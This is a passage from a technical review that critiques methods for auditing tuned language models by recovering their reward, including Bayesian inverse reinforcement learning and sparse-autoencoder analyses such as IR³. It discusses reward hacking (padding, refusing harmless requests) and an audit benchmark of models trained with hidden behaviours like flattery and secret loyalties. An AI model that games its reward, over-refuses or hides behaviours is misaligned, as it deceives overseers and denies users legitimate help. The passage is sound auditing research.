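Research on preference tuning gives further reason for caution. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half to find the most difficult pairs. Leaving these out of training improved results for four language models on two datasets. Mislabelling did not seem to be the main problem with these pairs, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for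 a 14-billion-parameter one.

These experiments tuned language models on human preferences instead of recovering a hidden reward, but DPO also fits a reward to preference pairs. The finding that smaller models cope worse with difficult pairs is relevant here because Patel and colleagues' reward model is small. However, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues that nearly tied pairs are useful when the training method accounts for their difficulty.

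Patel and colleagues also varied the share of pairs in which the base model's output was toxic and the tuned model's was not. When such pairs were scarce, all methods did badly, and failure-aware IRL sometimes did worse than the baselines. As the share rose, failure-aware IRL improved fastest. An auditor who doesn't know that the reward concerned toxicity couldn't select pairs this way.

### The claim that failures narrow down the possible rewards

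Patel and colleagues also present a theorem that emphasising failures reduces the number of rewards that fit the data. They conclude that their method makes the reward more identifiable. The max-margin part of the theorem is simple. For a reward with weights $\theta$, each pair sets a condition

$$\theta \cdot \big(h(o^+) - h(o^-)\big) \ge M$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers representing a text, $o^+$ is the tuned model's output and $o^-$ is the base model's. Raising the required gap for failures from $M$ to $M_{\text{fail}}$ can only remove possible weights, so the set shrinks.

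However, the rewards that the stricter margin removes may differ from the remaining ones only in scale. Suppose some weights give three pairs gaps of 0.9, 1.5 and 4. These gaps satisfy an ordinary margin of 0.8, but the weights are ruled out if the first pair is a failure that requires a gap of 1.6. Doubling the weights gives gaps of 1.8, 3 and 8, which meet every condition. The doubled reward ranks all texts exactly as before, and its STARC distance from the original is zero. Any reward that ranks every pair correctly can be scaled up until it meets the stricter margin, so the margin doesn't rule out any such reward's ranking of texts.

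Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1, which makes the size of a margin meaningful. Patel and colleagues' loss limits only the correction's weights, and that limit weakens as $\lambda$ decays. They note in their appendix that the margin in max-margin IRL can be rescaled along with the weights without affecting the solution.

With a limit on the size of the weights, stricter margins could rule out some rankings, possibly including the true reward's. Suppose the true reward, scaled up to that limit, gives a nearly tied pair a gap of 0.3. A required gap of 0.5 excludes the true reward and favours rewards that exaggerate the difference. If the base model happened to write the better response in some pair, even the ordinary condition excludes the true reward. If the pairs contradict one another, no reward satisfies them all, so both sets are empty.

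The max-entropy part considers all rewards whose total loss stays below some fixed level. Giving failures more weight raises the loss, so fewer rewards qualify. By that standard, counting every pair twice would also reduce ambiguity, although it adds no information. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed that the ambiguity depends on the kind of data and that some of it remains even with unlimited data, so reweighting the same pairs can't remove it.

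The theorem also covers lowering the temperature for failures, but its proof wrongly assumes that this always raises the loss. It does so only for pairs ranked in the wrong order. For a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1, reducing $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. The set of qualifying rewards may therefore grow.

Extra weight may not change the result of long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weighting had a clear effect early on, but this had largely disappeared by the end of training. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. In linear models, the direction of the parameter vector then converges to one that depends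 only on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weighting's effect.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) confirms the result for linear models and adds that weighting matters for examples the model can't separate. In reward recovery, then, extra weight on failures makes little lasting difference if some reward ranks all the training pairs correctly. If no reward does, the extra weight changes the recovered reward, possibly for the worse, as in the example with two responses. Early stopping could preserve an effect of the weighting in either case.

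Lowering the temperature multiplies the gap instead of the loss. Kini (2021) proved in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that linear classifiers trained well past perfect accuracy need this kind of change to adjust their margins. But late in training, it may do the opposite of what Patel and colleagues want. The loss then depends on $\Delta/\tau$, so a failure with a temperature of 0.5 needs only half the gap of an ordinary pair with a temperature of 1 to reach the same loss.

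Patel and colleagues infer from their theorem that results from failure-aware IRL should vary no more between training runs than those from ordinary IRL. They report that the variation fell, but in their table the STARC error varies more for all four failure-aware variants than for either baseline.

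## Keeping a range of possible rewards instead of one

Joselowitz and colleagues couldn't tell which of their eight similarly accurate rewards was closest to the true one. Bou and colleagues instead estimate how probable each candidate reward is. They posted their paper, *The Alignment Auditor*, in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their method recovers a usable reward for avoiding toxicity and a weaker one for helpfulness. Their measure of the remaining ambiguity is less convincing, because it would fall even if someone labelled the training pairs at random.

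### A probability distribution over weights

The recovered reward is again a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a text, $\hat R(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is the average of the language model's representations of the tokens in the response $o$, and $\theta$ contains one weight for each number. The researchers standardise the numbers so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training texts.

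Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero. This is the *prior*. They then apply the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of outputs, with the tuned model's output $o^+$ again counted as preferred to the base model's output $o^-$:

$$P(o^+ \text{ preferred to } o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\, \theta \cdot (\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability of the observed pairs under those weights. The result is the *posterior*, a distribution that favours weights that explain the pairs well.

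No simple formula gives this posterior, and Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in the study, has 2,048 weights to infer. The researchers therefore use a *variational approximation*, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler kind. Theirs has a separate bell curve for each weight, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

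$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\Big[\sum \log P(o^+ \text{ preferred to } o^- \mid \theta)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

where $q$ is the approximate posterior. The first term favours weights that rank the pairs correctly, and the second charges for departing from the prior. Cai, Yuan and colleagues, in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, had already applied variational Bayesian IRL to language models, but they used it to align a model with human feedback instead of auditing a finished one.

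Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal groups. They fit the posterior to the first group, use the result as the prior for the second, and so on through the fifth. After each round they calculate the *log-determinant*, which is the sum of $\log \sigma_i^2$ over all weights when each weight has its own separate bell curve. A lower value means a narrower posterior. They take a steady fall as evidence that fewer rewards remain plausible, and would treat a rise as a warning of conflicting data or an unsuitable reward model.

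### Accuracy on toxicity and helpfulness

The main experiments used Pythia, SmolLM and Llama models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and an appendix adds Llama-3.1-8B. As before, the researchers tuned each model with PPO against a toxicity classifier. The responses were only about 20 tokens long. In a second task, the true reward was a public reward model for helpfulness.

| Task | Model | Pairwise accuracy | AUC on single texts | F1 on single texts |
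|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.916 | 0.847 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 | 0.630 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 | 0.645 |

A pairwise accuracy of about 75% is better than it sounds, because many pairs contain little to detect. Even on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the base models wrote something toxic only 12% to 26% of the time. Suppose a base model does so 25% of the time and the tuned model never does. A reward that detected toxicity perfectly but couldn't tell harmless texts apart would rank all the pairs with toxic text correctly and half of the others by chance, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

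The recovered reward did better than that, so under the same assumptions it must have ranked at least two-thirds of the harmless pairs correctly. It may have learned that the true reward scores a mild sentence higher than a borderline one. It may also have learned patterns in the tuned model's output that are unrelated to toxicity. The true reward's accuracy on the same pairs would show how much room for improvement remained, but the results tables don't include it.

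The larger model's results fit a low ceiling on pairwise accuracy. The larger model separated toxic from harmless texts much better than the smaller one, yet its pairwise accuracy was only two percentage points higher. Bou and colleagues conclude that rewards become easier to recover as models grow. However, each language model supplied both the outputs to explain and the features for explaining them, so better features alone could account for the improvement. Using the 8-billion-parameter model's features on the smaller model's outputs would test this.

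Size made almost no difference on helpfulness. One likely reason is that the formula scores a response without its prompt. A toxic sentence is usually toxic whatever came before it, but a recipe is helpful only if the user asked about cooking. The recovered reward could capture whether a response is polite or detailed, as helpful answers tend to be, but not whether it addresses the question.

Bou and colleagues also report that the rewards' probabilities are well *calibrated*, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. However, the Brier score they report for Llama-3.2-1B on toxicity, 0.053, is too low to be an ordinary Brier score for the same predictions, 24.8% of which are wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A wrong prediction assigns a probability of at least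 0.5 to the wrong outcome, so its squared error is at least 0.25, and the average over all pairs must be at least 0.248 × 0.25 = 0.062.

The cause may be Platt scaling, a recalibration step that adjusts every score by a fitted slope and offset. If each pair listed the tuned model's output first, the first output would always be the correct answer, and a large enough offset would make almost every prediction look right. Readers could then learn little about the reward from the pairwise calibration figures.

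### Why the posterior always narrows

For the variational approximation that Bou and colleagues use, the best variance for each weight satisfies a simple equation:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathbb{E}_q\big[p(1-p)\big]\,\big(\phi_i(o^+) - \phi_i(o^-)\big)^2$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the tuned model's output is preferred. Each pair adds a positive amount to the *precision* (the inverse of the variance), or zero if the two texts have the same value of feature $i$. A fully trained posterior can therefore never widen from one round to the next. The log-determinant falls steadily because of the formula, and conflicting pairs would not produce the warning the researchers intend.

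Conflicting pairs narrow the posterior faster than consistent ones. The term $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%, so an undecided pair adds about five times as much precision. If someone randomly shuffled which output in each pair counted as the tuned model's, then with enough pairs the predictions would stay near 50% and the posterior would become very narrow around weights close to zero. Those weights would correctly show that nothing distinguishes the two groups of texts, but an auditor who looked only at the log-determinant would wrongly conclude that the audit had gone unusually well.

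The approximation also hides ambiguity that matters to auditors. Suppose swear words and exclamation marks always appear together in the training texts, and each has its own weight with a prior variance of 1. The pairs can determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. If the data add 9 units of precision to each weight, the approximation lowers both variances to 0.1. The exact posterior would leave each at 0.53, and the difference between the weights would be as uncertain as it was under the prior. An auditor using the approximation would see two precise estimates, although the data can't show whether the reward penalises swearing or exclamation marks. Features inside language models are often correlated, so this could affect many weights.

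The method removes other ambiguities by assumption. Fixing $\alpha$ sets the reward's unknown scale, and the formula leaves out the unknown constant for each prompt. With unlimited varied pairs, the posterior would shrink towards a single point even though the true ambiguity remained. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, the posterior would concentrate on the best available approximation.

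The log-determinant is also misleading for comparing models of different sizes, because it is a sum over weights. Bou and colleagues report −897 for Llama-3.2-1B on toxicity and −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B, and present this as a sign that the larger model's reward is more identifiable. But its reward has 4,096 weights, twice as many as the smaller model's. Dividing by the number of weights gives −0.44 for the smaller model and −0.31 for the larger one, which correspond to typical variances of 0.65 and 0.73. By this measure, the larger model's weights are less certain. The same is true on helpfulness, where the typical variances are 0.68 and 0.75.

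### One round or five

Bou and colleagues compared single-round fitting with the five-round procedure on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty about the reward, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

They credit the sequential updates with eliminating ambiguity that accuracy alone doesn't reveal. But splitting the data into rounds adds no information. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (2013) points out that using each posterior as the next prior is exact if every step follows Bayes' theorem. One round on all the pairs would then give the same posterior as five rounds on a fifth of them each. The practical advantage of sequential updates is that a researcher can add new data without reprocessing the old.

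The gap has two possible explanations. The single round may have used only a fifth of the pairs, or the approximation error may have accumulated differently over five rounds than over one.

The size of the gap favours the first explanation. If the prior variance was 1 and the data were equally informative about every weight, a log-determinant of −196 over 2,048 weights means that the data added about 0.10 to each weight's precision. Five times as much data would add 0.50 and bring the log-determinant to −833, fairly close to the reported −897. Bou and colleagues also use "single-round inference" elsewhere for the reward after the first of the five rounds. However, they report that pairwise accuracy rose from round to round, which doesn't fit with the single-round accuracy being slightly higher than the final one. The difference is less than one percentage point, so it could be chance.

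The approximation is a weaker explanation. If each preference were modeled with a bell curve instead of the Bradley–Terry formula, approximating the weights with separate bell curves would give the same variances in one round or five, because each pair would add a fixed amount of precision. With the Bradley–Terry formula, that amount depends on how confident the predictions are, so the variances can differ. But for the approximation to explain the difference, the pairs would have had to be about 5.5 times as informative in the five-round run. The researchers found that pairwise predictions became more confident as the rounds went on, which makes later pairs less informative.

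That finding is also a problem for the first explanation, because it implies that five rounds should have narrowed the posterior somewhat less than five times as much data would suggest, not more. Incomplete training may have played a part. The sequential procedure ran for 15,000 steps in total, 3,000 per round. Fitting all the pairs in one long run would separate the effects of data, approximation and training time.

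Approximation can still affect the means of the weights, and so the recovered reward. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) studies this kind of updating, which approximates the posterior after each batch of data and uses the result as the next prior. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) derives how much of a small error in a prior's mean remains after an update. For a single weight, the remaining fraction is roughly the posterior variance divided by the prior variance.

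If −196 is the log-determinant after the first of the five rounds, the typical variance fell from 0.91 after that round to 0.65 after the last. The later rounds would then make the posterior look more certain while leaving about 71% of an early error in a weight uncorrected.

### Ambiguous texts and uncertain rewards

A prediction of 50% can mean two things. Every plausible reward may agree that two texts are equally good, or half of the plausible rewards may strongly prefer one text and half the other. More data would help only in the second case. Bou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the total uncertainty, which they measure as entropy:

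$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid o, \mathcal D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid o, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguous data}} + \underbrace{I(\theta; y \mid o, \mathcal D)}_{\text{uncertain reward}}$$

Here $y$ is the preference label and $\mathcal D$ is the training data. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about $y$ that would remain if we knew the weights. The second, called *mutual information*, measures how much the plausible rewards differ in their predictions of $y$.

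If every plausible reward gives a probability of 50%, the total entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value, and all of it comes from the data. If half the rewards give 95% and half give 5%, the total is still 0.69, but each reward has an entropy of only 0.20, and the remaining 0.49 comes from disagreement between rewards.

Total entropy for single texts fell only from about 0.64 in the first round to 0.57 in the last. Mutual information was low, so Bou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining uncertainty to texts that are inherently hard to classify as toxic or harmless.

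This conclusion depends on the features being good enough. If two texts differ in toxicity but have nearly the same features, every plausible set of weights will give them similar rewards, and the uncertainty will be classed as ambiguity in the data. Switching from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B raised the AUC on single texts from 0.832 to 0.916. Although the two models also wrote different texts, this suggests that some of the apparent ambiguity came from the smaller model's features. The conclusion also depends on the approximation, because variances that are too small make the plausible rewards look more alike than they are.

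### Uncertainty as distance from the training data

Bou and colleagues use the variance of a text's reward under the posterior as a warning that the recovered reward may be unreliable. They found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and the text's distance from the training data, and conclude that the method detects unfamiliar inputs.

Most of this correlation follows from the choice of a linear reward. If the weights have separate bell curves, the variance of a text's reward is

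$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat R(o)\big] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

Standardisation places the average training text at zero, so this is a squared distance from that average, with each feature weighted by its variance. Before training on any pairs, all the variances are equal and the formula gives an ordinary squared distance. Training lowers the variances by different amounts, but their typical value is still 0.65, so the result should remain close to that distance.

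The researchers used the Mahalanobis distance, which also adjusts for correlations between features, so the match needn't be perfect. But a high correlation would be likely whatever reward the method recovered, because the formula for uncertainty doesn't include the means of the weights. Reversing the sign of every mean would make the recovered reward favour toxicity but leave each text's uncertainty unchanged.

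Knowing how far a text is from the training data can still help an auditor. A reward fitted to short replies may be meaningless on computer code, and a high variance would flag this. A low variance shows only that a text resembles the training texts in these features, so its estimated reward could still be wrong.

### The planted-keyword test

Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. They hoped to expose *shortcuts*, where a reward relies on an incidental feature instead of the quality it should measure. They compared three signals, with 20% to 50% of the outputs affected.

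| Signal | AUC for detecting affected outputs |
|---|---|
| Score from a toxicity classifier | 0.55–0.58 |
| Average recovered reward | 0.63–0.70 |
| Variance of the recovered reward | 0.86–0.88 |

The researchers take the gap as evidence that auditing the recovered reward reveals problems that checking outputs for toxicity would miss. But the toxicity classifier is a poor baseline for this task. An irrelevant word doesn't make a text toxic, so a good classifier should give affected and unaffected outputs similar scores, which would put its AUC near 0.5.

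A fairer baseline would be the distance from the training data, calculated without any reward. The variance is nearly the same quantity, so this distance would probably detect the keywords about as well. If so, the test shows that the features can be used to detect unusual words, which doesn't require IRL.

The middle row is more informative about the reward. The baseline classifier appears to be the one that supplied the true reward. If so, the keywords changed the recovered reward more than they changed the true reward, which is an error in the recovery. The rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered were similarly sensitive to a harmless paraphrase.

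This test might also miss a real shortcut. Suppose the tuned model often began its replies with "Thanks", and the recovered reward gave that word a high weight. Because "Thanks" would be common in the training pairs, the method would have plenty of data about its weight and would assign it a small variance. Replies containing the word would then look familiar and their reward would seem trustworthy, even if the true reward didn't depend on thanking people. A better test would plant a keyword in most of the tuned model's training outputs and check whether the method flags it.

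### Retraining on the recovered reward

In the last stage, Bou and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B again with PPO, using the posterior mean from each round as the reward. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments, such as "Edit. And", or by stopping almost immediately. Training was unstable, and the final toxicity was higher than with the later rewards.

From the second round onwards, the model wrote fluent text and stayed mostly on topic. Its average reward and KL divergence curves were close to those from training on the true reward, and toxicity fell by a similar amount. The published samples are more mixed. One response from the fourth-round model, taken partway through training, still contains a swear word. A third-round response contains no swearing but complains that an unnamed "they" control the media. Toxicity classifiers may miss that kind of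 hostility, so the true reward might not have discouraged it either.

This is the strongest evidence that the method recovers something useful, but it also shows how little pairwise accuracy can reveal about a reward. If the single-round results in the comparison above describe the first-round reward, that reward ranked 76% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the final one, yet the model trained on it wrote gibberish. The reward's accuracy on ordinary sentences evidently didn't extend to the fragments the model produced during PPO.

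Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement after the first round to the narrower posterior. However, retraining used only the mean weights, so the width of the posterior had no direct effect. Under the earlier assumptions, the typical variance would also have fallen only from about 0.91 to 0.83 between the first and second rounds. More data is a simpler explanation, since the second reward was learned from twice as many pairs. A method that returns a single reward might have improved just as much with the extra data.

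The variance could have been used at this stage to penalize the reward of any high-variance text, so that PPO gains less from producing text unlike the training texts. If fragments like "Edit. And" lie far from the training texts, such a penalty might have prevented the first-round failure without more data. Comparing retraining with and without the penalty would test whether keeping a range of rewards is better than keeping only the average.

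## Reading the reward from a model's internal activations

Two research groups have looked for the reward inside a neural network, using *sparse autoencoders* to make its internal state readable. Marks and colleagues examined the tuned model itself, in work first posted in October 2023. In February 2026, Beigi and colleagues proposed IR³, a method that fits a separate reward network to the two models' outputs and examines that network. The features it finds therefore belong to the auditor's reward network, not to the tuned model.

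### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A single number rarely stands for one thing, because the model seems to represent more concepts than a layer has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It approximates the activations $h$ as a sum:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

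Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction called a *feature*, $f_i$ is how active that feature is on the current text, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually many more features than numbers in $h$, but training lets only a few be active at once. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most and give the feature a label such as "film reviews", often with a language model's help.

A readable label doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three kinds found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth kind, TopK, which IR³ uses, found 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts held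 at or near random values did about as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for readability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing of the model.

### An early attempt with sentiment ratings

Marks and colleagues were looking for *learned feedback patterns*, their term for patterns in a model's activations that RLHF produces and that improve its performance on the tuning task. They tuned three models with 70 to 160 million parameters on the sentiment reward described earlier, which adds up ratings of individual words. They then worked as follows:

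1. Find the five layers whose weights differ most between the base and tuned models.
2. Train sparse autoencoders on the tuned model's activations in those layers.
3. Run contrasting texts through the tuned model and record how the features differ between them.
4. Fit a *probe*, a simple linear model that estimates the feedback from these differences.
5. Compare the probe's estimates with the true word ratings.

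The third step takes differences between texts, not between the base and tuned models, so a probe could succeed by using knowledge of sentiment that the model had before tuning. Running the same probe on the base model would test this, but the published results include no such control.

| Model | Kendall's tau with the true ratings | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
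|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.04 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.09 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.02 | 76% | 84% |

The correlations are very weak, and only the one for Pythia-160m is statistically significant. They are also hard to reconcile with the other two columns. If 60% of the words were positive, which is roughly what the reported significance levels imply, the sign accuracies for Pythia-160m would give a tau of at least 0.24, even if the probe ranked words of the same sign at random. The eleven randomly chosen words the paper lists for GPT-Neo-125m give a tau of nearly 0.6 instead of 0.02. Either the correlations come from a different set of words, or one set of figures is wrong.

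When a probe disagrees with the true rating, it is also unclear whether the error comes from the probe or the tuned model. For "precious", the probe estimated −0.81 against a true rating of 2.7. Marks and colleagues suggest that a linear probe may be too simple to recover such detailed ratings, and that the tuned model may not have learned them. The errors were larger for words the model rarely wrote, which fits the second explanation, since PPO had fewer chances to reinforce those words.

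The researchers also tuned models with DPO, some to be helpful assistants and some to be toxic. The probes only had to classify the feedback as positive or negative, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. This is suspiciously high, given that the ordinary reward models that Razin and colleagues trained predicted only about 75% of preferences on held-out chat responses. In the probe's inputs, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation and mostly separated the two classes, so the texts probably differed in some obvious way that a model could detect without any tuning.

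Marks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the features that appeared in two autoencoders of different sizes. The descriptions included "film-related content and reviews" and expressions of negative sentiment. In a separate run with a sentiment classifier as the reward, 21 of 50 features from the tuned model concerned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the base model. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn that the sample texts can skew the labels, because a feature for criticism of any kind will look like a feature for film criticism if GPT-4 sees only film reviews. They conclude that it isn't possible to tell from these descriptions whether the model had properly learned its reward.

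### Splitting a recovered reward into features

IR³ starts from outputs alone. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues take one response from the tuned model and four from the base model, then train a network to pick out the tuned model's response:

$$P(\text{tuned model wrote } y_i) = \frac{e^{\hat R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat R(x,y_j)}}$$

If each model gave only one response, this would be the Bradley–Terry fit on output pairs. The reward network has 98 million parameters and is trained on 50,000 contrasts between the models.

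The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, using each of five public reward models in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the abstract cites the highest figure. Models retrained on the recovered rewards achieved on average 94% of the original gain in true reward, and in 48% of comparisons GPT-4 preferred their responses to the tuned model's. Applying DPO directly to the same outputs worked slightly better, at 49.6%, so the main reason to fit a separate reward network is to examine it.

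The network's last layer makes this straightforward, because it calculates the reward as a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. Splitting the activations into features therefore splits the reward too:

$$\hat R(x,y) \approx c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y), \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i$$

A feature with a positive $\omega_i$ raises the reward when it is active. The researchers also penalise the autoencoder for errors in the reward, so that it mainly learns features that affect the reward.

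### Finding reward hacking

An auditor needs about 100 to 500 responses already labelled as hacked to find the features responsible for reward hacking. IR³ takes each feature's average contribution to the reward of these responses, subtracts its usual average, and divides by its usual standard deviation. It flags the feature if the result is above 2 and the feature raises the reward of hacked responses.

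Suppose a feature for answering the question adds 1.5 to the reward of hacked responses. If it usually adds 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its index is 0.2. A feature for restating the question adds 0.9 to the reward of hacked responses, but it usually adds 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its index is 2.3. IR³ flags the restating feature even though it adds less to the reward.

Beigi and colleagues tried this on three kinds of reward hacking: long-windedness, refusing harmless requests, and a synthetic case in which tuning on a flawed reward lowers a separate "gold" reward that stands for real quality. The method flagged 22 features for long-windedness, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for excessive refusal. GPT-4o labelled them using only text from the hacked examples, so a feature that is active on any long answer might have received a label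 such as "padding".

The combined contribution of the flagged features can also be used to detect hacked responses. The table compares its AUC with those of the reward used in tuning and a simple rule, such as response length, for each kind of hacking.

| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | Reward used in tuning | Simple rule | Average precision of flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
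| Long-windedness | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Excessive refusal | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The abstract reports precision above 90%, but none of the tables shows this. Average precision, which covers all cutoffs, was between 78% and 84%. A stricter cutoff might raise precision above 90% but would miss more hacked responses.

The comparison also favours IR³ because only its detector uses labelled examples of hacking. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how much such a control can matter in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems, and some of its features separated the two groups cleanly. But a classifier that only counted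 words and phrases had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions, and length, the presence of a boxed answer and the presence of a finished reasoning section together gave an AUC of about 0.70. The features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, not whether the reasoning was good. The features IR³ flags could similarly reflect something as simple as length.

### Repairing the model

IR³ then separates the recovered reward into $\hat R_{\text{hack}}$, the part from flagged features, and $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$, the rest. The simplest repair tunes the model further on the clean part alone. Another also penalises the hacking part:

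$$\hat R_{\text{repair}} = \hat R_{\text{clean}} - \eta\, \hat R_{\text{hack}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. A third version caps the hacking part instead of fixing a penalty. The cheapest avoids reinforcement learning by sampling 16 responses to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the one with the highest repaired reward.

With the penalty, the gap between the flawed and gold rewards in the synthetic case fell from 1.86 to 0.41, while the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, compared with 14.5% for an existing method, InfoRM, and the model still refused about 91% of harmful requests. These are large improvements, but the experiments don't show that finding the right features was essential. Repeating the repair with the same number of randomly chosen features, or with a penalty from an ordinary classifier of hacked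 responses, would help test that.

The effect of repair on the model's other abilities is unknown. Beigi and colleagues write that capabilities stay within 3% of the original model's, but their tables give no benchmark scores for repaired models. They give scores only for models retrained on the whole recovered reward, before any repair. Those models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original tuned model on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

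The need for labelled examples also limits the method to kinds of hacking that someone has already noticed. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way around this for existing reward models. It uses pairs of responses written to differ in format or style to find the autoencoder features that respond to the difference, then suppresses those features when the reward model scores new text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that developers can adjust each feature's weight. An auditor could try either technique on a recovered reward, although writing the paired responses would still require guessing what to vary.

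### What activations add to outputs

IR³ doesn't resolve any of the ambiguity in the reward, because it uses the autoencoder only after fitting the reward network to outputs. Beigi and colleagues prove that their recovered reward still has an unknown constant for each prompt. They say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour.

How the reward is split into features also depends on the autoencoder. One autoencoder might divide a reward of 2 into two contributions of 1, while another divides it into 3 and −1, so an auditor would get a different account of the same reward from each. Fitting several reward networks and autoencoders from different random starting points would show which features appear consistently.

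Reading the tuned model's activations wouldn't help in the ideal case either. If two rewards lead to exactly the same tuned model, the activations are also the same, so there is no way to tell from them which reward the developer used. Real training might leave more evidence, because some versions of PPO train the language model's own network to predict the expected reward as well as to write text. That prediction depends on the overall level of reward for each prompt, which can't be determined from the model's outputs, and traces of it might remain in the activations. Neither study tested whether they do.

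Activations could still help an auditor form hypotheses, but there is little evidence that sparse autoencoders do this better than sampling more responses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding autoencoder features made little difference. Tools that generated many varied prompts and returned the model's responses raised the success rate to 52–58%. These models learned their behaviours from examples and documents instead of a reward. The agent also saw features from only 50 generic prompts, so a more targeted search might do better.

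### Whether the features cause the behaviour

Marks and colleagues tested for causation by switching off the features that GPT-4 had linked to the sentiment task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m, and stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. These effects are small, and the researchers report no comparison with switching off other features. On texts that the probes rated as strongly positive, the chosen features were active two to five times as often as the average feature. Removing such active features might disrupt the model's writing regardless of what they represented.

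The repair experiments in IR³ show that changing the recovered reward changes a model trained on it. They don't show that the flagged features exist in the tuned model or caused the original hacking.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the best causal evidence in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from a base model and its later checkpoints, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout training. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to solve maths problems, receiving a reward only for correct answers in a required format. The features that grew most during training were active on paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and mathematical formatting.

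Adding these features to the base model's activations raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 60%, slightly more than the 53% after training. The share that were also correct rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after training. Adding random directions had no comparable effect. But the share of correct answers regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33%, which is within the margin of error.

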